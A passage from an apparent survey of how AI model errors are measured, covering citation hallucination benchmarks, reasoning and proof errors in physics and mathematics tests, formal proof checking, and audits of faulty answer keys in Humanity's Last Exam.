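| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
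| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The average mixes units, because three of its four parts are shares of claims and the fourth is a share of responses. A user is better off reading the column for the relevant field. For example, an engineer choosing a coding assistant would pick GPT-5.2-thinking with search, whose rate on coding was about half that of the model with the best average.

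Search helped most with research and medical questions. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions or to Opus 4.5 on code. In both cases the rates rose by two or three points, which could be chance. Fan and colleagues could not test Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, so Gemini with search might do better than the best configuration in the table.

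For research questions, the researchers also report how often each of the two tests failed.

| Configuration | Reference fails | Content fails | Unsupported, among claims with a valid reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 48% |

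Under the marking instructions, the judge must fail the content whenever the reference fails, which inflates the content failure rate. The last column, calculated from the other figures, corrects for this. Even so, of the claims GPT-5.2-thinking attached to a valid reference, about half with search and nearly two-thirds without it went beyond what the source supports. Search nearly eliminated invented references for both models but left much of the misgrounding.

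Part of the gap between the two models may come from what they cite. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that it could not open from a link. A model is more likely to make a wrong claim about a paper when it has only seen the paper in a search result. Claims are also easier to match to an encyclopedia, though a researcher might prefer the paper.

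Within each family, larger and newer models hallucinated less. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, all without extended reasoning, and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. In coding tasks, the rate also varied by programming language. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of Python responses but in 63.3% of those in Scala, a much less common language.

Reasoning lowered the error rate for some models, but more reasoning did not reliably lower it further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without reasoning, and 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues note that models write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different references at low effort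 and 1,073 at high effort, so each answer had more chances to include an error even though the error rate per claim barely changed.

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they counted how many of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again. The share ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166), so direct repetition can account for only some of the later errors. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. Repeating the test with the first answer corrected before the follow-up questions would separate the two explanations.

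In coding conversations, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn. These conversations tend to start with a request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent functions that don't exist.

### How far to trust the judge

A language model gave almost every verdict in these results, so Fan and colleagues compared its work with people's. Two postgraduate students independently extracted and marked the claims in ten answers to research questions. This produced just over 120 claims and took around ten hours, because the students had to understand the cited papers first.

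| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HALLUHARD's judge matched the students' judgments on content most closely, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search. But its lead over SAFE is about seven claims, all from the same ten answers, so the ranking of the judges is tentative.

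In a second check, a human annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on content. The annotator knew each verdict before deciding, which may have made agreement more likely. Neither check covered medicine or code.

A judge's error rate of 12% matters less if its mistakes cancel out. If the judge wrongly rejected 10% of supported claims and never accepted an unsupported one, a true rate of 22% unsupported claims would appear as 30%. Fan and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mistake. The judge rejected a real court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers. It also accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks as the holding of a case about a product called "Fish-Fri", although the opinion states no such rule. Without a count of each kind, the size of any bias is unknown. The bias would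 have to be very large, and different with and without search, to explain a drop from 60% to 30%.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

Without search, GPT-5-thinking got about 1% of its claims wrong on LongFact and 87.3% wrong on HALLUHARD's research questions. HALLUHARD's questions are harder, and its standard of proof is also much higher. It requires support for a claim in the source that the model named, while LongFact's checker accepts support from anywhere on the web.

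Fan and colleagues also instruct the judge to fail a claim if the source supports only part of it. One answer recommended guiding students through difficulties with questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" and cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck. The book argues for teaching strategies to students who struggle, but it does not contain those questions, so the judge rejected the claim. The students who checked the claim had accepted it, and nothing in it was false as advice about teaching.

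*FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) compared several ways of checking claims in medical text. Six models from 2023 and 2024 summarized medical papers and answered biomedical questions. Eight people with a medical background scored 80 of the resulting texts for correctness, from 1 to 100, using both the source document and Wikipedia. One of the automatic methods was FActScore with Wikipedia alone. Another used a language model as judge, which checked each claim against the source document and then checked any that failed against Wikipedia. The strictest method accepted a claim only if it was supported by both that judge and a smaller model trained to detect whether one text implies another.

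| Task | Wikipedia alone | Language-model judge, document and Wikipedia | Both judges must agree | Medical annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 54.8 | 96.9 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 52.5 | 97.6 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Answers from supplied passages | 38.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Closed-book answers | 71.3 | 88.2 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

When Wikipedia was the only reference, nearly half of the claims in the summaries had no support, although the annotators scored the same texts at 84. Much of what a new medical paper reports is not in Wikipedia, so a checker that treats missing evidence as an error will penalize correct summaries. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the annotators scored each text as a whole, not each claim.

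When both judges had to agree, the method's scores came within four or five points of the annotators' on the first three tasks. On closed-book answers, it gave half the annotators' score, and FActScore came closer. Afzal and colleagues compared the two-judge method with human opinion on 20 texts per task, which is too few to settle which method to use. But the two-judge method failed on closed-book answers, where there is no supplied document and a reliable check would be most useful.

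Even two checks against the same source can give very different scores. When GPT-4o mini answered from supplied passages, the language-model judge found that the passages supported 25.4% of its claims, and that 97.3% were supported once the judge could also use Wikipedia. FActScore found support in Wikipedia for only 19.4% of the claims. If both programs had checked claims against Wikipedia in the same way, the judge's combined figure could not have exceeded 44.8% (25.4% plus 19.4%). They must have retrieved different articles or applied different standards, so naming the source is not enough to make a score reproducible.

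A supported claim can also be false, for instance when an answer accurately cites a medical guideline that has since changed. The share of false statements from Opus 4.5 could therefore be higher or lower than its 30.2%. In the three fields with citations, that figure means that about three times in ten, a reader who checks a reference won't find full support for the claim. A lawyer can't use such a claim in a brief, even if it is true. To find out how many of the unsupported claims are false, specialists would have to check a sample of them against evidence beyond the cited source.

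## Errors in calculations, derivations and proofs

A calculation can start from true facts and still be wrong. Suppose a model writes that all metals conduct electricity, that graphite conducts electricity, and that graphite is therefore a metal. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A step that the earlier steps don't justify is a reasoning error. Readers can catch a false fact by looking it up, but to catch a reasoning error they have to check whether the step follows from the earlier ones. Some definitions of hallucination, such as Fan and colleagues', exclude reasoning errors.

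| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula for the regime | Using a drag formula for slow, syrupy flow on a golf ball in flight |
| Dropped condition | Dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x and reporting only x = 3, although x = 0 also works |
| Unit error | Entering 20 °C in the gas law instead of 293 kelvin |
| Sign error | Adding the work that a gas does on its surroundings to the gas's energy instead of subtracting it |
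| Unjustified step | Checking that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 and concluding that it always is (it fails at n = 40) |
| Circular argument | Proving that (sin x)/x tends to 1 as x tends to 0 by using the derivative of sin x, which depends on that limit |
| Right answer by a wrong route | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |

### A slip that leads to a believable number

An engineer asks how much power a 60% efficient pump needs to push two litres of water a second through 100 metres of smooth, level pipe with an internal diameter of 5 centimetres. An invented answer might run as follows.

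| Step | Working | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed of the water | 0.002 m³/s ÷ 0.00196 m² = 1.02 m/s | Right |
| 2. Reynolds number | 1000 × 1.02 × 0.05 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 51,000 | Right |
| 3. Friction factor | f = 64/Re ≈ 0.00126 | First wrong step |
| 4. Pressure drop | f × (length ÷ diameter) × (density × speed² ÷ 2) ≈ 1,300 Pa | Follows from step 3 |
| 5. Pump power | 1,300 × 0.002 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 4.3 W | Follows from step 4 |

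The Reynolds number (Re) compares the momentum of a flow with the stickiness of the fluid. The formula in step 3 holds when the fluid moves in smooth layers, which in a pipe means a Reynolds number below about 2,300. The flow here has a Reynolds number of 51,000, so it is turbulent. A standard formula for turbulent flow in smooth pipes, f = 0.316/Re^0.25, gives a friction factor of about 0.021. With that factor, the pressure drop is about 22,000 Pa and the pump needs about 73 W, roughly 17 times the answer's figure.

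Little in the answer looks suspicious. The formula f = 64/Re is standard in fluid mechanics textbooks, so a program that checked claims one at a time would probably pass it. The arithmetic is right, the units cancel, and small pumps that draw 4 W exist. A reader can spot the mistake only from the 51,000 in step 2, and only if they know what it implies for step 3.

Current models make the same kind of mistake in much harder work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. An agent is a model together with software that lets it use tools, such as running code. In one problem, about a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used formulas from a relevant paper without adapting them from five dimensions to four.

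### How errors add up over a long chain

Errors compound across the steps of a derivation as they do across the claims in a long answer. If each step is independently right with probability p, and one wrong step makes the result wrong, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step chain has about a 60% chance of being right.

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
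|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

As with claims, the formula assumes that errors are independent. It also assumes that the model never corrects one. Neither assumption holds well in practice. GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems on electronic structure, and the error spread across the set, making several answers wrong. The formula would count these as independent errors. The model solved 21 of the 50 problems with web search and 26 without it, and Chandra and colleagues attribute most of this unexpected result to the linked set.

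Error correction has an even larger effect. If a model catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, 99% accuracy per step becomes 99.9%, and a 50-step chain succeeds 95% of the time instead of 60%. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent in the same study, wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem on average. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of ruining the answer, the agent would solve only about 16% of problems of that length, but it solved 98%. Either errors that would ruin an answer are extremely rare, or the agent repairs most of them, which it can do by running code and searching the literature.

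Correction seems to work less well over a long project. The physicist Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, writes that models working on a research problem for a week still drift, make inconsistent choices and forget earlier results. This is one physicist's experience, without a measured rate, but a 50-step calculation would rarely reveal that kind of forgetting.

### Marking only the final answer

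The easiest way to measure reasoning errors is to mark only the final answer. This requires answers that a model can't guess and that a program can compare. Because one formula can take many equivalent forms, Chandra and colleagues supplied numerical values with their problems and marked the resulting numbers. This method gives full credit for a correct answer reached by invalid working, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. It also gives no credit for the correct steps in the pump answer, where two of the five were right and two more followed correctly from the mistake.

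CritPt is the best-known test of this kind in physics. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, used the unpublished work of more than 50 physicists to create 71 challenges, each about the size of a beginner's research project. They also split these into 190 smaller tasks, called checkpoints, to see how far a model could get. GPT-5, the best model in September 2025, averaged 5.7% on the full challenges, and coding tools raised the best score to around 10%.

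Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest score on the original questions, 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. That figure probably understates what the models can do. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists at Yale and elsewhere derive their own answers to 56 of the challenges and repair faulty questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a published score of 32.3%, averaged 87.5% over four attempts on the 54 challenges the physicists kept, and solved 94.4% of them at least once.

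The two scores come from different test conditions as well as different marking. Artificial Analysis runs the original test without an agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools, while Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside one. They also left 14 challenges unreviewed. Tools can raise scores substantially. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, an agent system for physics problems, raised Kimi K2.6's score on CritPt from 8% to 21.4%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% in the Yale tests without tools, so tools can't explain the whole gap.

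CritPt's developers have since released version 2, in which models can run code but cannot go online. When it came out, seven leading models solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each of those models must therefore have scored at least 43%, more than any model has scored on the original. Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40 problems in its main index.

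TheoPhysEval, from October 2026, gives the clearest recent evidence on these errors. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day without AI and usually requires adapting a known technique to a new case.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
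| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent ran once, so a difference of two or three problems means little. The gap between the top two and the rest is too large to be due to chance. For calculations like these, avoiding the weaker agents matters much more than choosing among the leading ones.

Such scores cover only well-posed problems with a definite answer. Ansari and colleagues also gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

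### The errors that remain

Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions, from CritPt and five other physics tests, that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. Few of the failures they describe involve a missing fact or bad arithmetic.

The model often did the physics correctly but reported the wrong quantity. One question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that physicists use to avoid counting equivalent diagrams twice. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but reported the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. In a question about light passing through two slits, it used the wavelength that the question told it to leave out, again in all four attempts. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree would not have caught either mistake.

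In other cases the model's conclusion held for only some of the situations that the question allowed. One question asked whether a system was superconducting, and explicitly included the limit in which electrons cannot hop from site to site. Electrons can still form pairs in that limit, but the system is not a superconductor because the electrons cannot move. All four attempts overlooked this limit and accepted the claim that the system was superconducting.

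The model also applied sound principles where they did not hold. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path until one of them lands. In all four attempts at one such problem, the model applied this rule to the fragments' landing points. The fragments may land at different times, so those points do not describe the system at any one moment. In another problem, three of the four attempts copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related quantity, where the sign is correct, into an answer where it is not. This error is similar to the one with the friction formula in the pump example.

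Chandra and colleagues saw similar errors in Claude Opus 5.5. With web search, it found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting data, although the question specified different data. It did not make this mistake without search. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible when it had no search. A test that checks only final answers marks all of these as wrong, so the researchers had to read the working to tell the errors apart.

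### Finding the first wrong step

Step-level marking grades the working itself. *ProcessBench* (Zheng et al., 2024) set the usual form of the task. A grader receives a mathematics problem and a solution divided into numbered steps, and must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Errors include miscalculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts.

The task stops at the first error because graders can disagree about whether later steps are correct. In the pump answer, they should agree on step 3, but step 4 is a correct calculation from a wrong friction factor. One grader might pass it because the method is right, and another might fail it because the number is wrong.

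ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which people marked the errors. Its score combines a, the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the exact first error, with b, the share of correct solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that passes every solution locates none of the errors (a = 0) and passes all of the correct solutions (b = 1), so it scores 0. A grader that locates 60% of the errors and passes 90% of the correct solutions scores 0.72.

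The early results were mixed. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that process reward models, which are trained to rate each step, often did worse on hard problems than general models prompted to critique the solution. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o.

*ProcessBench* does not control which kinds of error appear, so it can't easily show which ones a grader misses. For the later *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a language model inserted chosen types of error into correct solutions. This gives enough examples of each type, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than ones that models make naturally. ProcessBench is still used, including in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which describes a grader that estimates, after each step, the chance that the reasoning so far is valid, and reports the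 first step at which this falls below 50%. In that paper's comparison, a model trained on a large number of marked steps still had the best overall result on ProcessBench.

Automatic checkers have recently become much better at finding known errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested them on papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors in a set of papers with one error each.

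A high detection rate is less useful if the checker also raises many false alarms. Suppose a checker flags 99% of wrong steps but also 5% of correct ones. In a 50-step derivation with one wrong step, it will raise about 2.5 false alarms on average.

In November 2026, a widely shared post reported 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers, found with Claude Opus 5.5. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of them were the model's own mistakes. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, checked a few. The first error listed was a paper's claim that its simulations match observations. Torrey considered the claim perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. A few checks can't establish what share of the 872 is wrong, but an author would need to go through such a list by hand before safely acting on it.

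### Experts grading whole proofs

In many mathematical problems, the result is given and the task is to prove it, so there is no final number to check. An expert therefore reads the whole argument and gives partial credit for real progress.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, graded the proofs that language models wrote for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the country's strongest high school students with six problems worth seven points each. The models first tested, in March 2025, averaged less than 5% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, scored about 25%. Some of these models had done very well in competitions that mark only a numerical answer. The olympiad problems were also harder, so the difference in marking does not explain the whole gap.

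The graders found four main kinds of failure: steps that did not follow, unproved assumptions, strategies that could not work, and algebra mistakes. The first two are particularly damaging in a proof. Generalizing a pattern from small numbers may well give the right answer, which would get full marks in a contest that asks only for the answer, but it does not prove that the pattern holds in general.

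Those scores are now out of date. In July 2025, four months after the test, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. By autumn 2026, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carried a million-dollar prize, and a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the way connections spread through a random network.

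A model's error rate can't be calculated from its successes on famous problems, because failed attempts usually go unpublished. A mathematician who receives a new proof from a model still has to check all of it because, as Khaitan and colleagues found, a model can treat a plausible first step as a complete proof. This checking is slow, and few people may be qualified to do it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

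Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms and theorems it has already accepted, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

An accepted proof therefore contains none of the errors that step-level marking is meant to catch. A proof in Lean cannot cancel x from both sides of x² = 3x without showing that x is not 0. Lean also rejects circular arguments, because a proof can use only results accepted earlier, and it does not accept 40 examples as a proof for every number. An author can mark a gap to fill in later or add an axiom, but readers can find these quickly because Lean can list everything a proof depends on.

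Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They write that for every number N, there are two different primes p and q above N for which p − q is at most 2. This looks right but does not require p to be the larger prime. If q is larger, p − q is negative and the condition always holds. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof would show only that there are infinitely many primes. Somebody who understands the problem therefore has to read the statement and the definitions in it. That is far less work than reading a long proof, but a mistake in the statement or definitions can make the whole proof worthless.

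The same limit applies to physics. Lean could confirm that a friction factor of 64/Re gives a pressure drop of about 1,300 Pa in the pump example, but experiments are needed to establish whether the formula describes water in a real pipe. If the formal version of the formula required Re to be below 2,300, the proof would fail at step 3 because Re is 51,000. If the author left that condition out, Lean would accept the calculation, which leads to the wrong pump.

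Formal checking gives a clear count of successes but is less informative about failures. A model may have a sound proof in ordinary language and be unable to write it in Lean, so the share of problems without an accepted proof is not the share of arguments that are wrong. The nine computer-checked proofs in Khaitan and colleagues' test on 87 open conjectures are therefore a firm minimum for the number of sound proofs.

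### Running code against tests

Software developers usually measure errors by running the code. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected one. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Artificial Analysis uses for programming and other computer work, a task counts as solved only if every test passes. CritPt uses a similar method in physics for some answers, which are short Python functions. These are harder to guess than a single number because they have to be right for many inputs.

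A formal proof covers every input that its statement allows, unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody chose. Suppose a model writes a function that returns 64/Re for any flow. Every test at a Reynolds number below 2,300 will pass, but a test at 51,000, where the flow is turbulent, will fail. A programmer who thinks of adding that test probably already knows about turbulence, and so may be the least likely to need the test.

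Code can also pass every test and still be a poor change, for example because other developers cannot understand it. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether the maintainers of a real project would accept a model's change, using written criteria as well as tests. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The tests give the same result each time, but a language model judges the written criteria and can make its own reasoning errors.

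## Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the mark. Human and language model graders also make mistakes. A measured error rate therefore reflects errors in the answer key and grading as well as the model's own, and the share due to the test grows as models improve.

### How a wrong key distorts a good score

Suppose a model answers 3% of questions wrongly and the answer key is wrong on 5%. Assume that these errors are independent and that a wrong answer never matches a wrong key. An answer is then marked correct only when both the model and the key are right, which happens on 0.97 × 0.95 = 92.15% of questions. The model's measured error rate is therefore 7.9%, more than twice the true rate. On 4.85% of questions the model is right and the key is wrong, so 62% of the answers marked wrong are correct.

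| True error rate of the model | Measured error rate, with 5% of keys wrong | Share of measured errors that are correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 3% | 7.9% | 62% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 83% |

Reducing the true error rate from 3% to 1% removes two-thirds of the model's errors, but the measured error rate falls by only about a quarter. Even a perfect model would score 95%, a limit known as the noise ceiling.

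Old benchmarks also become less informative because models master the easy questions first, which leaves fewer questions that separate models (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026). Any wrong keys among the remaining questions then have more influence on the ranking. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models have statistically similar scores close to its ceiling, and stagnated when the scores are similar but the ceiling may be far off. The two are often hard to tell apart because few benchmarks have a reliable estimate of the ceiling.

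When the key to a four-option multiple-choice question is wrong, a random wrong answer will match it a third of the time. A model that learned the same textbook mistake as the person who wrote the question will match the key more often and get credit for the mistake. A score well above the noise ceiling may therefore mean that the model has learned the key itself, including its mistakes.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

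Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the expert benchmark used earlier to measure calibration, has had more outside checking than most benchmarks. Its selection process made wrong answer keys likely. According to Scale Labs, contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and about 13,000 advanced to human review because leading models had failed them. A question with a wrong key almost always passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would account for about 1,400 of the 13,000 questions, or 11%.

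The human reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to check an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions would take a specialist much longer.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions using human review and an automated search for published evidence for or against each answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with the literature. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which each lasted about a millisecond, and theory predicts that a larger amount would be a reactive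 solid.

In response, the exam's organizers, Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, ran their own review. They estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, compared with 15.4% across the whole exam. Counting a question as disputed whenever a single reviewer dissented would raise the 18% to 25%. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting a dispute. FutureHouse also counted misleading answers, and it checked answers against published papers, which can be wrong. The organizers were assessing their own exam.

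*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had outside experts judge each question, its answer and the question author's worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to identify questions where their answers consistently differed from the answer key. Alibaba's own experts made the final decisions and passed 668 questions unchanged. For the rest, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs that would keep what each question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 uncertain.

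Many repairs affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so the low number of unchanged questions does not mean that nearly three-quarters of the keys were wrong. The changes in model scores imply that the team altered the wording or answer of roughly 650 questions, about a quarter of the exam.

One altered question was about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A small "draft" model proposes tokens, and the main model accepts each one with a probability that depends on the likelihood both models assign to it. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the value given by the algorithm's formula. An engineer might still defend the original answer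 as a description of real hardware, so the question's wording matters as much as the key.

The repairs raised the scores of all seven models in the results table. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | Accuracy on original exam | Accuracy on repaired exam | Changed questions, before repair | Changed questions, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
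| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models stayed in the same order, except that two were no longer tied. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The faulty questions had made all the models look worse and more overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36% on the whole exam, and from 63% to 28% on the changed questions.

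If 15.4% of keys were wrong, as the organizers estimated, and the earlier assumptions held, a model's true accuracy would be its measured accuracy divided by 0.846. This gives 47.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, almost the same as its score on the repaired exam, and 39.4% for GPT-5.2, about four points below its repaired score. The gap for GPT-5.2 may mean that the exam has more faulty questions than the organizers estimated. The audit may also have been better at finding wrong keys that lowered models' scores than ones that raised them, because it treated a key's disagreement with the models as one warning sign. That would make the repaired scores too high.

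Several refined versions of the exam now exist. FutureHouse released a smaller vetted set of biology and chemistry questions, and HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions. HLE-Rolling, which the organizers keep correcting with outside feedback, had a new release in September 2026. According to Scale Labs, HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones that the organizers had held back, so its scores are not comparable with those on the original exam.

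Removing questions with unreliable keys makes the remaining set more accurate but increases random error. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way with 2,500 questions and three with 1,000. The smaller set is worth using if the removed questions had a high rate of wrong keys, because keeping them would reduce random error but not the error from wrong keys.

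### A metric that ranked a doctor below GPT-3.5

An accurate reference answer does not help if the metric measures something other than accuracy. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) describes how this happened in the researchers' own work at the University of California, Berkeley.

The researchers built a set of 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write both the voting questions and their answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public sources, and a physician only answered them. One of these questions was whether joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers mean psoriatic arthritis. The researchers also put all 64 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model at the time, and ran the human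 and model answers through a program that calculated twelve scores.

The main metric, the Total Hallucination Score, starts with the number of fact-like claims per 100 words. It subtracts references to real-world evidence and phrases that mark the text as fiction, such as "purely fictional". A higher score is supposed to mean a higher risk of hallucination.

| Medical answers | Fact-like claims | References to evidence | Fiction markers | Total Hallucination Score |
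|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 14.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 14.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.97 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 3.19 |

The researchers treated the physician's answers as the truth, but those answers scored more than four times as high as the model's. They made many claims in few words and cited no sources. When the researchers asked about this, the physician said that doctors do not cite sources to patients and, when pressed for a source, answered "med school". On the voting questions, the practitioner's answers did refer to evidence, and they scored lower than the model's (9.2 against 11.0).

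Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must be involved from the start. A physician at the first meeting could have warned them that doctors do not cite sources when they talk, and they could have asked for sources or chosen another measure. But the case is stronger evidence against the metric than for involving experts early. The score does not test whether a claim is true, so it would penalize a short, accurate answer in any field, no matter when the expert joined. The comparison between the two subjects also relies on only one expert in each.

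### How far experts agree

Two experts who mark the same answers will disagree on some of them, and the percentage on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two pharmacists each mark 100 answers about drug interactions.

| | Pharmacist B: correct | Pharmacist B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pharmacist A: correct** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Pharmacist A: wrong** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

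They agree on 85 answers, which seems high. However, both mark most answers correct, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both pharmacists would mark an answer correct 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of the time and wrong 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6% of the time, so p_e is about 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 when calculated with the unrounded p_e. The pharmacists achieved only about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

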